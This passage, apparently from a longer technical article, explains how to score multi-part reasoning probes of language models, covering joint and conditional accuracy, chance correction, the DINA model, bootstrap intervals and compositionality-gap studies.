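| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 24.5% | 74.4% | 68.6% |

Gemini 3 Flash, which could not search the web in this test, stated slightly more of the intermediate conclusions correctly than GPT-5.5 but completed only 25 questions, compared with 35 for GPT-5.5. With only 102 questions, many differences between models are uncertain. The scores also depend on what each system wrote down. Guo and colleagues did not ask for each conclusion separately, so a system that found a fact but left it out of its response got no credit for it.

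### All parts correct or partial credit

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (Dong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two ways of counting. Its benchmark, ChomskyBench, tests whether a model can carry out the steps of abstract machines. The Chomsky hierarchy sorts formal languages, which are sets of strings that obey a rule, by the kind of machine that can recognize them. It runs from regular languages at the bottom, which need only a fixed amount of memory, to recursively enumerable languages at the top, which need a machine with unlimited memory.

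One question describes a machine that recognizes palindromes and asks the model to run it on the string "abba". The model has to report how many steps the machine takes, its final state (accept or reject), and how many of each of two kinds of marks it leaves. A program checks the answers. Dong and colleagues use "accuracy" to mean the share of questions with every part correct, which is a joint score. Their "pass ratio" is a mean part accuracy, the average share of correct parts per question.

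They tested 12 models, all released in 2024 or 2025. These are four of the results for recursively enumerable languages:

| Model | Accuracy (every part correct) | Pass ratio |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.7% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5 | 21.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 41.3% |

Sonnet 4 has the highest pass ratio of the four models but a lower accuracy than o3 and GPT-5, so the choice of score can reverse a ranking. The percentages imply 23 questions at this level, of which o3 completed five and Sonnet 4 three. On the questions it failed to complete, Sonnet 4 got about 44% of the parts right, compared with about 35% for o3. GPT-4o completed only one question, but its pass ratio is not far below the others. o3's lead of two questions over Sonnet 4 could easily be chance, so it does not establish that o3 is better at this level.

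Models with similar pass ratios can also differ in how many questions they complete. On 29 questions about an easier class, the deterministic context-free languages, o3 and GPT-5 had pass ratios of 49.1% and 45.7%, but o3 completed six questions and GPT-5 completed two.

The averages over all levels are less reliable than the figures for each level. The figures for each level imply a total of 125 questions, but the averages appear to divide by 115, the benchmark total that Dong and colleagues give. For example, o3 completed 32 of 125 questions, or 25.6%, according to the figures for each level, but its published average is 27.8%.

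Neither score is enough to calculate conditional conclusion accuracy, because a tester needs to know which parts were right together on the same probe.

### Two models with equal part accuracies

Suppose two models answer the same 100 probes. Each gets all the intermediate parts right on 80 probes and the conclusion right on 70. Model X gets both right on 70 probes, and model Y gets both right on 50. These numbers determine the rest of each model's table.

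| Model X | Conclusion right | Conclusion wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate parts right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| An intermediate part wrong | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

| Model Y | Conclusion right | Conclusion wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate parts right | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| An intermediate part wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Model X's conditional conclusion accuracy is 70/80, or 87.5%, and Model Y's is 50/80, or 62.5%. A tester who reported only that each model scored 80% on the intermediate parts and 70% on the conclusion would miss this difference. Both models gave 30 wrong conclusions, but all 30 of Y's followed correct intermediate answers, compared with only 10 of X's.

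Model Y reaches the right conclusion every time it gets an intermediate part wrong. A real model could produce the same table by answering "no" to every conclusion question, regardless of its calculations. Suppose "no" is correct on 70 of the 100 probes, including all 20 on which the model miscalculates. The model would then be right on those 20 and on 50 of the other 80, and wrong on the 30 probes where the answer is "yes".

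The follow-through scores cannot be calculated from the tables alone. When the intermediate answers are right, as they are on 80 probes, a conclusion follows from them only if it is also right, so X gets credit for 70 of those probes and Y for 50. On the other 20, the tester has to check whether each conclusion follows from the model's own wrong answers. Until that is done, X's score could be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and Y's from 50% to 70%.

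The 80 probes that pass the gate may also differ between the models. If X miscalculates on the hardest probes and Y on the easiest, X's conditional score comes from easier probes than Y's. A tester can check this by recalculating both scores on the probes where both models got the intermediate parts right. That leaves at least 60 probes in this example, but possibly very few when the models are weak or the probes are long.

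### Limits on the joint score

Models X and Y are the two extremes that their part accuracies allow. Let a be the share of probes with correct intermediate parts, b the share with a correct conclusion, and J the joint score. Adding a and b counts the probes with both right twice, so the share of probes with at least one of them right is a + b − J. That share cannot be more than 1, which means that J is at least a + b − 1. J also cannot be negative, and it cannot be larger than a or b. Together:

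max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(a, b)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.7, the joint score must be between 0.5 and 0.7. Dividing by a puts conditional conclusion accuracy between 62.5% and 87.5%.

The limits are close together when the parts are easy. If a and b are both 95%, the joint score must be between 90% and 95%, so the joint score adds little to the part accuracies. If both are 50%, it can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. For more than two parts, the upper limit is the lowest part accuracy, and the lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the error rates, or zero if that is negative.

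If a model got the conclusion right equally often whether or not it got the intermediate parts right, the two would be statistically independent, and the expected joint score would be a × b. With the accuracies of X and Y, that is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The conditional conclusion accuracy would then be 56/80, or 70%, the same as the accuracy on all conclusions. X is above this reference point and Y below it.

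*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) reports scores of this kind for pairs of equivalent questions. Each question lists who stands in front of whom and asks about the two people at the ends of the line. The second version reorders the facts and restates some of them, for example as "Bob is behind Amy" instead of "Amy is in front of Bob". GPT-5-mini was right on 70.0% of the original questions and 72.0% of the rewritten ones. With those accuracies, it could have answered both questions correctly in anywhere from 42% to 70% of the pairs, and the expected share would be 50.4% if its results on the two versions were independent. It answered both correctly in 54.6% of the pairs.

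So knowing whether GPT-5-mini got one version right was little help in predicting whether it got the other right, although the two versions had the same answer. It got exactly one of the two right on 32.9% of the pairs. The accuracies on the two versions don't show this, because they were nearly equal. The changes mostly cancelled out, with the model going from right to wrong on 278 pairs and from wrong to right on 314.

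Jiang and Zhai divide all pairs into shares R (both right), D (both wrong) and U (exactly one right). The mean accuracy is R + U/2, and the two answers agree on a share R + D of the pairs. When GPT-4.1 had to keep track of 1,024 names, it answered both versions correctly on only 56.8% of the pairs and exactly one correctly on 32.7%, so its mean accuracy was 73.1%.

### Why independence is only a reference point

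A joint score above a × b does not show that a model used its intermediate answers to reach the conclusion, because the parts of a probe are about the same case and some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 probes are easy and 50 are hard, and that within each group the conclusion is independent of the intermediate parts.

| Probes | Intermediate parts right | Conclusion right | Both right |
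|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| 50 hard | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| All 100 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

On the hard probes, the model gets the intermediate parts right 60% of the time and the conclusion right 50% of the time, so it gets both right on 30%, or 15 probes. Over all 100 probes, the part accuracies are again 80% and 70%, but the joint score is 60% instead of 56%. When the intermediate parts are right, the conclusion is right 75% of the time instead of 70%. The model never reasoned from one part to the next, so the extra joint successes come only from mixing easy and hard probes.

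Separate models also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, even though their answers don't build on one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. Overuse of the label "contradiction" accounted for about half of the unanimous errors, so a shared bias, and not only difficulty, can lead models to fail on the same items.

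*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) examines how strongly different models' answers are correlated in two collections of test results. The correlations became much smaller once the statistical model allowed for some questions being harder than others, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. To account for difficulty in linked questions, a tester can compare the joint score with a × b separately for easy and hard probes, though the result still depends on how the tester decides which probes are hard.

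*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) points out that shared formatting and an answer's position in the reply can make steps depend on each other and change how often each step succeeds. If a model breaks the required format, a program may reject all of its answers to a probe. This lowers the part accuracies, but because the failures occur on the same probes, the joint score is higher than the product of the part accuracies.

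When a test has few groups, it can be hard to tell whether a pass rate above the product of the single-question accuracies is more than chance. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) includes a visual test that gives credit only when a model answers all eight questions in a group correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 88.12% of the single questions correctly and passed 50% of the groups. If its answers were independent, it would pass 0.8812⁸, or 36.4%, of the groups. But the percentages imply only about 20 groups, so it passed 10 where independence predicts about 7, and a difference that small could be chance.

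### Longer probes and lucky guesses

Adding parts to a probe lowers the joint score even if the new parts are as easy as the existing ones. The table gives the expected joint score if the parts are independent.

| Accuracy on each part | 2 parts | 4 parts | 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 60% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 11% |

A model that is right 95% of the time on each of ten independent parts gets all ten right on only about 60% of the probes, because 0.95¹⁰ is 0.599. To get all ten right on 95% of the probes, it would need to be right about 99.5% of the time on each part. Errors in the answer key lower the joint score further.

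Joint scores from probes of different lengths are misleading to compare. Suppose one model scores 70% on two-part probes and another scores 60% on ten-part probes. Under independence, the first model is right on about 84% of the parts (the square root of 0.7) and the second on about 95% (the tenth root of 0.6), so the model with the lower joint score answers the parts much more reliably. These conversions are rough, since real parts are rarely independent or equally hard. It is safer to give both models the same probes, or to report the joint score separately for each length.

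For all three models that Guo and colleagues examined by number of required conclusions, the strict score fell as that number rose from 10 to 11–12, and fell again at 13–15. They interpret this as growing pressure on complete success. But each additional conclusion is another opportunity to fail, so the decline does not show that models reason less well at each step of a long chain. GPT-5.5's dependency-aware score rose between the first two ranges before it fell.

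The chance of guessing a whole group correctly also depends on the number of possible answers to each question. *RGB-Th-Bench* (2025) tests models on pairs of ordinary and thermal images and groups its yes-or-no questions in fours. Random guessing gets 50% of the single questions right but only 6.25% of the groups. With four options per question, the figures would be 25% and about 0.4%. Guessing therefore adds little to a joint score, but the score also hides differences between weak models, because most of them score close to zero on long groups.

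The earlier parts do not protect conditional conclusion accuracy from guessing in this way. If a model gets (a), (b) and (c) right and then guesses (d) at random, it is right half the time, and more numerical parts before (d) would not change that. Its follow-through score on such probes is also 50%. A common adjustment subtracts the chance level and divides by the room left above it:

adjusted score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

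Adjusting for a chance rate of 50% lowers model X's conditional score from 87.5% to 75% and model Y's from 62.5% to 25%. But 25% is still too high if Y always answers "no". "No" is correct for 50 of the 80 probes that pass Y's gate, so always answering "no" scores 62.5%, the same as Y. Against that baseline, Y's adjusted score is zero. A tester can avoid this problem by making "yes" and "no" equally common among the correct conclusions, then checking that they are still about equally common among the probes that pass the gate.

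Jiang and Zhai similarly adjust agreement for chance. If a model answers yes on a share q of all questions, two independent answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². A model that answers yes 80% of the time would give matching answers on 68% of pairs even if its answers didn't depend on the questions' content. Qwen3.5-9B's adjusted agreement, averaged over all lengths, was 0.00, although its answers matched on 75.3% of the pairs with eight names.

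### Choosing a score

The choice of score depends on what the tester wants to know. Of the four main scores, only the follow-through score works without an answer key, as a coherence measure for probabilities does. It needs only a rule for what follows from the earlier answers.

| What the tester wants to know | Score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts and calculations can the model get right? | Accuracy on each part, or the mean over parts | The chance level of each part |
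| How often does the model get the whole case right? | Joint score | The number of parts and the product of the part accuracies |
| Does the model reach the right conclusion when its other answers are right? | Conditional conclusion accuracy | The number of probes that passed the gate, and what a fixed answer would score on them |
| Does the conclusion fit the model's own answers, right or wrong? | Follow-through score | The rule for what follows, and whether a program, a person or a model applied it |
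| How much of the case does the model get right without relying on a wrong answer? | Dependency-aware score | Which parts depend on which |

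## Telling conclusion errors from slips and lucky guesses

A model can answer a part correctly without being able to work it out. If it then gets the conclusion wrong, its answers look like a conclusion error, although the fault lies in its inability to work out the part.

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 short probes, each with one multiple-choice part with four options and a yes-or-no conclusion question that depends on it. The model can do the part on 600 probes but slips on 5% of those. It guesses on the other 400 and is right 25% of the time. Its conclusion is always right when it can do the part and right half the time when it cannot.

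| | Probes | Part right | Part right, conclusion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can do the part | 600 | 570 | 0 |
| Model cannot do the part | 400 | 100 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 670 | 50 |

This model never draws a wrong conclusion from something it has worked out. Yet of the 670 probes with a correct part, 50 (7.5%) have a wrong conclusion.

Almost all of this comes from lucky guesses. Without any slips, the figure would still be 50/700, or 7.1%. The figure also depends heavily on how strong the model is. A model that can do the part on only 300 of the 1,000 probes, with the same rates otherwise, would get the conclusion wrong on 19% of the probes where it got the part right. A tester comparing the two models would think the weaker one was worse at drawing conclusions, when it is only worse at the part.

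A model can also slip on the conclusion question. If the first model did so on 2% of the conclusions it could draw, the apparent error rate would rise from 7.5% to 9.2%.

### Asking for the part twice

The tester can ask for the part twice, in separate conversations, and count a probe only if both answers are right. If the attempts are independent, the model gets both right on 600 × 0.95², or about 542, of the probes it can do. It gets both right by luck on 400 × 0.25², or 25, of the others, and half of those have a wrong conclusion. The apparent error rate falls to 12.5/566.5, or about 2.2%. Requiring a third correct answer would lower it to 0.6%.

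The attempts can differ only if the model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so a second attempt mostly repeats the first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise in test scores. On a true-or-false question, a temperature of zero turns a 60% chance of being right into 100%, and a 40% chance into 0%. In a probe, a lucky guess would then be right on every attempt.

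### Errors that recur on every attempt

Repeated attempts don't filter out lucky guesses that the model makes every time. Suppose the model repeats all 100 lucky guesses in the example. Two attempts then leave 542 probes that the model can do and all 100 that it cannot, so the apparent error rate is 50/642, or 7.8%. This is slightly higher than with one attempt, because the second attempt removed only probes on which the model slipped.

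A model that always chooses option B would produce this result, because it would answer about a quarter of the questions correctly, and the same ones on every attempt. A faulty method can also produce it. In the medical probe, a model might read "90%" as "nine people", however many people are ill. It would then answer 9 to part (a) every time, which is correct only because 10 people are ill.

Wrong answers recur as well. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 randomly sampled answers all mean the same thing. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, measured how common such errors are. They gave 26 models, nearly all of them older open models, multiple-choice questions ten times each, and called a model sure of an answer if it gave the same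 one at least nine times. These are four of their results on general-knowledge questions at a temperature of 0.3:

| Model | Sure and wrong | Unsure, and most frequent answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 29% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15% | 2% |

The three larger models made almost all of their errors consistently, so asking again would rarely have exposed an error. Raising the temperature to 1.0 cut the "sure and wrong" share of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22% to 7%, but the "unsure" share rose from 14% to 29%. Its errors became more scattered, and its average accuracy fell slightly.

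The nine-in-ten rule excludes random guessing. With four options, a random guesser would match the key at least nine times in ten on only about 3 questions in 100,000. But passing does not show that a model has the 99% reliability Pinhanez and colleagues intend. A model that gives its preferred answer 90% of the time passes on about 74% of questions.

To catch a fixed guess or a faulty method, the tester has to change the case. With 20 ill people instead of 10, the correct answer to (a) is 18, but the model that reads "90%" as "nine people" still answers 9. The number of versions needed depends on how easy the answer is to guess. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) calculates this number for a model that has lost count and guesses near the true value. If the model guesses among 20 values, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exactly right on more than half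 of 9 different lengths. If it guesses among only 4 values, the tester needs 49 lengths to make the chance that low.

### The DINA model

Education researchers faced the same problem with pupils, and they developed statistical models that estimate slips and lucky guesses from the answers. These are latent-class models, which sort test-takers into groups that nobody can observe directly, such as pupils who have a skill and pupils who lack it. One of the simplest is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, define its ingredients:

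- The Q-matrix is a table that lists which skills each question needs.
- A skill profile lists which skills a test-taker has.
- The slip parameter *s* of a question is the chance that a test-taker who has every skill it needs gets it wrong.
- The guess parameter *g* is the chance that a test-taker who lacks at least one of those skills gets it right.

The "and" means that a test-taker needs all the skills. Lacking one is as bad as lacking several. The model also assumes that, once the profile is fixed, the answers are independent of each other. The probability of a response pattern is then a sum over all possible profiles:

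P(pattern) = Σ over profiles [share of the profile × product over questions of P(answer | profile)]

For a test-taker with the required skills, P(answer | profile) is 1 − *s* for a right answer and *s* for a wrong one. For any other test-taker, it is *g* for a right answer and 1 − *g* for a wrong one.

A tester can apply this to a single language model by treating each probe as a test-taker, because the model may be able to do the part in one case and not in another. Suppose the earlier example is changed so that on 6% of all probes the model can do the part but cannot draw the conclusion. On those probes, it guesses the conclusion and is right half the time. It also slips on 2% of the conclusions it can draw. The tester now sees a correct part followed by a wrong conclusion on some probes.

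| What the model can do on the probe | Share of probes | Chance of this pattern | Share × chance | Probability given the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part and conclusion (so it slipped) | 54% | 0.95 × 0.02 | 1.0% | 12% |
| Part only (a real conclusion error) | 6% | 0.95 × 0.5 | 2.9% | 32% |
| Not the part (so it got lucky) | 40% | 0.25 × 0.5 | 5.0% | 56% |

The last column is each product divided by their total, 8.9%. A single pattern of this kind is therefore more likely to come from a lucky guess than from a conclusion error. If the model gets the part right twice, independently, the probabilities become 20% for a slip, 55% for a conclusion error and 25% for luck.

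### When the data cannot settle the parameters

The calculation needs the slip and guess rates, and the answers alone may not reveal them. The model that never misreasons, from the start of this section, produces these frequencies:

| | Conclusion right | Conclusion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Part right | 62% | 5% |
| Part wrong | 18% | 15% |

A very different model would produce the same table. It can do the part on 67% of the probes, never slips or gets lucky on it, and draws the wrong conclusion 7.5% of the time. On the remaining 33%, it guesses the conclusion and is right slightly more than half the time. More probes of the same kind could never distinguish the two models, because different parameter values predict the same data. Statisticians call such parameters not identifiable.

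Gu and Xu proved exactly when the parameters of DINA are identifiable, given a known Q-matrix:

- For each skill, at least one question needs that skill and no other.
- At least three questions need each skill.
- After one single-skill question per skill is set aside, no two skills belong to exactly the same set of remaining questions.

Two skills therefore require at least five questions. For the medical probe, the tester could ask for the chance of illness in two versions of the case, supply the correct chance and ask for the conclusion in two versions, and ask for the conclusion once without supplying the chance. The questions that supply the chance are essential because without them, every conclusion question would also require the calculation.

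Gu and Xu also show that a large sample does not make up for a poor design. They simulated 100,000 test-takers answering ten questions, each with a true guess rate of 0.2. Eight questions required both of the skills being tested, and two required only one. For those two, guess rates of 0.199 and 0.201 fitted the data exactly as well as 0.321 and 0.046.

The proof assumes that every skill profile occurs and that having the skills makes a right answer more likely. DINA also assumes that slips and lucky guesses on different questions are independent, which is the least plausible assumption for language models. If the same faulty method gives the right number in both versions of the case, DINA will count that as evidence of skill.

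### Skill profiles of language models

Statisticians have applied DINA to language models, though with a different aim. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) used the answers of 2,765 models to 903 hard mathematics problems. They grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text, then adjusted the grouping using the answers. The average guess parameter was 0.15. They report 0.53 for slips, but their notation does not make clear whether this is the chance of a wrong answer or of a right one. Either way, a model with every required skill would miss a typical problem about half the time, which is too often for a slip in the ordinary sense. The parameter probably also reflects difficulty that the 28 skills do not capture.

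*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) profiled 3,811 models on 9,523 questions and 100 skills. It replaced the slip and guess parameters with a neural network that estimates each question's difficulty. The ability estimates for each skill had an average correlation of 0.96 between five training runs with different random starting points. But every run used the same Q-matrix, so an error in that table would affect all of them. GPT-4o-mini had proposed the skills, and human annotators rejected about one in six of the 780 skill assignments they checked.

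Both studies treat each language model as a test-taker and use its answers to many questions to estimate which skills it has. The resulting profile cannot show whether a particular wrong conclusion was a slip. *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (2025) comes closer by estimating, for each question, how much of a model's performance is due to reasoning, memorisation or guessing. These estimates depend on the assumption that a preference for certain answer positions is a sign of memorisation.

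### Sorting errors with six attempts

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sorted individual errors without estimating slip and guess rates. When an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got a question wrong, they asked it the same question six more times. They separately checked whether the model had the knowledge or could do the calculation the question required.

For GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they gave the model the chain of calculations from the reference solution, without the story or the results. The model had to complete the calculations, also six times, and passed if it reached the correct final number at least four times.

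| Label | Sums without the story | Original question, six attempts | Share of 471 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | Fails, with the same wrong answer at least 5 times | Not used | 7% |
| Knowledge deficit | Fails in other ways | Not used | 21% |
| Context distraction | Passes | Wrong 5 or 6 times | 47% |
| Unstable inference | Passes | Wrong 2 to 4 times | 20% |

The remaining 5% fitted none of the labels. Of the four labels, context distraction is the closest to a conclusion error, and unstable inference is the closest to a slip. But the 47% is not a rate of conclusion errors, because the reduced task specifies which sums to do. A model that misreads the story every time, and would choose the wrong sums, also gets the label "context distraction".

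With six attempts, the results also depend a lot on chance. A model that gets the original question wrong 70% of the time has a 42% chance of the label "context distraction" and a 57% chance of "unstable inference". A model that completes the sums correctly only half the time passes that check about a third of the time. Tong and colleagues describe the labels as "operational signatures, not identified latent causes".

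Their results also show that the classification of an error can depend on the check used. For 453 errors on questions about scientists, an earlier check had found that the model knew the relevant facts. Their newer check classified 66 of these as knowledge deficit.

### Confidence intervals from whole probes

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with a different sample of probes. The usual formula assumes that observations are independent, but answers within a probe are not, and neither are repeated attempts at the same question.

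Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error, which determines the width of the interval, was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he allowed for the shared passages. The 9,622 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

*GYROval* (2026) cites a standard formula for this loss, the design effect:

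design effect = 1 + ρ × (answers per group − 1)

Here ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With four parts per probe and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2.5, so 400 answers from 100 probes carry as much information as 160 independent answers.

A tester can avoid the formula by resampling whole probes, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

1. From the 100 probes, draw 100 at random, allowing the same probe to come up more than once.
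2. Keep all the parts and all the repeated attempts of each drawn probe together.
3. Apply the gate again and recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

The tester should apply the gate inside the loop because the number of probes that pass it varies between samples. To compare two models, the tester should use the same drawn probes for both. If the probes are variants of a few templates, the tester should draw whole templates instead of single probes. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, has a function that resamples whole groups in this way.

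The method fails when errors are very rare. If no conclusion error occurs in 100 probes, none occurs in any resample, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. In this case, a rough upper limit on the true rate is 3 divided by the number of probes that passed the gate, or about 5% if 57 passed. The standard formulas also have problems when there are few groups. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as a common minimum. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, of the methods it compared on simulated grouped questions, only a Bayesian model built for such groups gave reliable intervals.

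### How many probes a rare error requires

In the earlier example, about 57% of probes meet the requirement of two correct attempts, so the tester has to run nearly twice as many probes as the analysis needs.

| Aim | Probes past the gate | Probes to run |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one wrong conclusion with 95% probability, if the rate is 2% | 149 | 263 |
| Estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point | 753 | about 1,330 |
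| Distinguish a model that misreasons on 3% of the probes it can do from one that never does | 272 | about 480 |

The last row is the most relevant to conclusion errors. Lucky guesses alone produce an apparent rate of 2.2%, and misreasoning on 3% of the probes that the model can do raises it to 5.1%. With 480 probes, a standard significance test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only one attempt at the part, the rates would be 7.5% and 10.0%, and the tester would need about 1,350 probes for the same chance of detection.

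Repeating the same probes is a poor substitute for adding new ones. In an example from Miller, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice then reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because repeats don't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

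These numbers also depend on the tester knowing how often the model gets lucky. If the rate were 35% instead of 25%, a model that never misreasons would show an apparent error rate of 4.1% after two correct attempts, close to the 5.1% taken as a sign of misreasoning. The tester therefore needs to estimate the luck rate from the model's own answers, for example on new versions of the same cases, before interpreting a difference of a few percentage points.

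## Multi-step questions whose parts the model can answer

Conclusion errors are easy to look for in questions that need two facts, such as "When did the person who gave the 'I have a dream' speech die?" A model may correctly answer that Martin Luther King Jr. gave the speech and that he died on April 4, 1968, but still get the full question wrong. In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for how often this happens. The gap is the share of full questions a model gets wrong among those whose sub-questions it answers correctly, which equals one minus the conditional conclusion accuracy.

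Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), the questions were about celebrities and encyclopedic knowledge, and the models consistently failed some even though they could supply the two required facts separately. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues report in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) that this gap between answering the parts and answering the whole question did not shrink as the GPT-3 models grew.

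Press and colleagues also proposed a prompt called self-ask, which leads the model to write out a sub-question, answer it, and continue until it can answer the full question. The model then has the intermediate answer in its context when it reaches the final one. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentCoMa* that self-ask substantially reduced the gap on several tests, including Bamboogle, a set of 125 two-fact questions from Press and colleagues.

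Some later papers measure the gap by subtracting one accuracy from another, which ignores how answers to the same question are linked. Models X and Y from the section on scoring both had part accuracies of 80% and 70%, so subtraction gives each a gap of 10 points, while the original definition gives 12.5% for X and 37.5% for Y.

Khandelwal and Pavlick kept the answers paired when they tested newer models. They used 100 examples for each of four tasks, such as finding the capital of the country a park is in or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

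| Model | Full task wrong when both steps are right |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini (reasons before answering) | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasons before answering) | 31% |

Unlike in GPT-3, the gap shrank with model size, but it stopped shrinking between the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Some of these failures may come from misunderstanding the task, since the main prompts contained ten solved examples and a new input, with no instructions. For example, a model given book titles followed by years could mistake each author's birth year for the book's year of publication.

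### Chaining two school problems

Hosseini and colleagues built a test called Compositional GSM from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Each of its 1,200 items joins two problems, and the answer to the first replaces a number in the second. In their example, 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female. There are therefore 6 female unicorns in the Highlands, and this number becomes X in the second problem. There, Peter's locker has a volume of X cubic inches and is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's. Timothy's locker is therefore 48 cubic inches.

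They also gave each model the two problems separately, with X already replaced by the correct number. They then compared its accuracy on the pairs with the product of its two separate accuracies, which is the accuracy expected if the two results were independent. The product is a more reasonable baseline here than in most probes because the two stories are unrelated. The table shows how many percentage points each model fell below the product.

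| Model family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 1.1 | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | 5.8 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3, 70B and 8B | 4.9 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 9B | 18.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B and 7B | 2.6 | 21.9 |

The smaller models fell much further short, even when they scored almost as well as the larger ones on the ordinary test. For example, GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on the original GSM8K problems.

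Part of the shortfall came from the first problem, which several models solved less often when a second problem followed it, typically because they overlooked a word such as "each" or "per month". The rest came from the second problem, which models often got wrong after solving the first one correctly in the same reply. These cases resemble conclusion errors, since the model had already found the correct X, but the models may have used the right X and then miscalculated. Hosseini and colleagues describe the mistakes as subtle errors and missed details in the second problem.

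A control experiment on four Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models shows that the extra text was not the main cause. When the first problem was in the prompt but the second did not depend on it, accuracy on the second barely fell. Models also did better when they wrote a short Python program in which one line sets X to the first answer. This raised accuracy on the pairs by a relative 69% for the 8B Llama 3 model and 2% for the 70B model. But the program also does the arithmetic, so the improvement does not show that substituting X was the difficulty.

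### Mixing common sense with arithmetic

Each AgentCoMa question combines a commonsense choice with one arithmetic operation. For example, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and all electrical items must go into a weatherproof cabinet. How many items go in? The first sub-question asks which items are electrical. The second names the drill, the cords and the leaf blower and asks only for their total, which is 5.

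Alazraki and colleagues had experts write 260 such cases without help from language models, and used 180 of them to test 61 open models. The median model scored above 85% on each sub-question but only 42% on the full question. These are some of the results, along with those of 45 people without special expertise:

| | Common sense | Arithmetic | Both | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
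| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6% | 97.8% | 93.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 94.4% | 95.6% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

The human participants did worse than the best models on the sub-questions but better on the full questions. No participant answered both a full question and its sub-questions, so the 78.9% combines answers from different people and cannot be used to measure the gap between the same person's results on the two.

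All the models wrote out their reasoning, and self-ask only slightly narrowed the difference between "both" and "full question". For the 16 models that Alazraki and colleagues examined more closely, the difference averaged 29 points with ordinary step-by-step prompting and 27 with self-ask. Models trained to reason still showed a difference, though the limit of 2,048 tokens per reply may have cut some of the longer reasoning short.

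Alazraki and colleagues contrast this with two older tests whose steps are all of one type. On MultiArith, which chains two simple sums, the models got almost everything right, which leaves little room for a gap. On Bamboogle, the 16 models answered both sub-questions correctly in 53% of cases and the full question in 52%, a gap the researchers call negligible.

That conclusion depends on subtracting the two averages. The paper also reports that in 19% of the wrong full answers on Bamboogle, the model had both sub-answers right. These failures make up about 9% of all questions, but the subtraction nearly cancels them out because models also answered about 8% of the full questions correctly despite missing a sub-question. Among questions with both sub-answers right, models failed the full question roughly 17% of the time on Bamboogle and about 45% on AgentCoMa. Both figures are rough because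 they combine averages over models, but they suggest that Bamboogle has a smaller gap than AgentCoMa rather than no gap.

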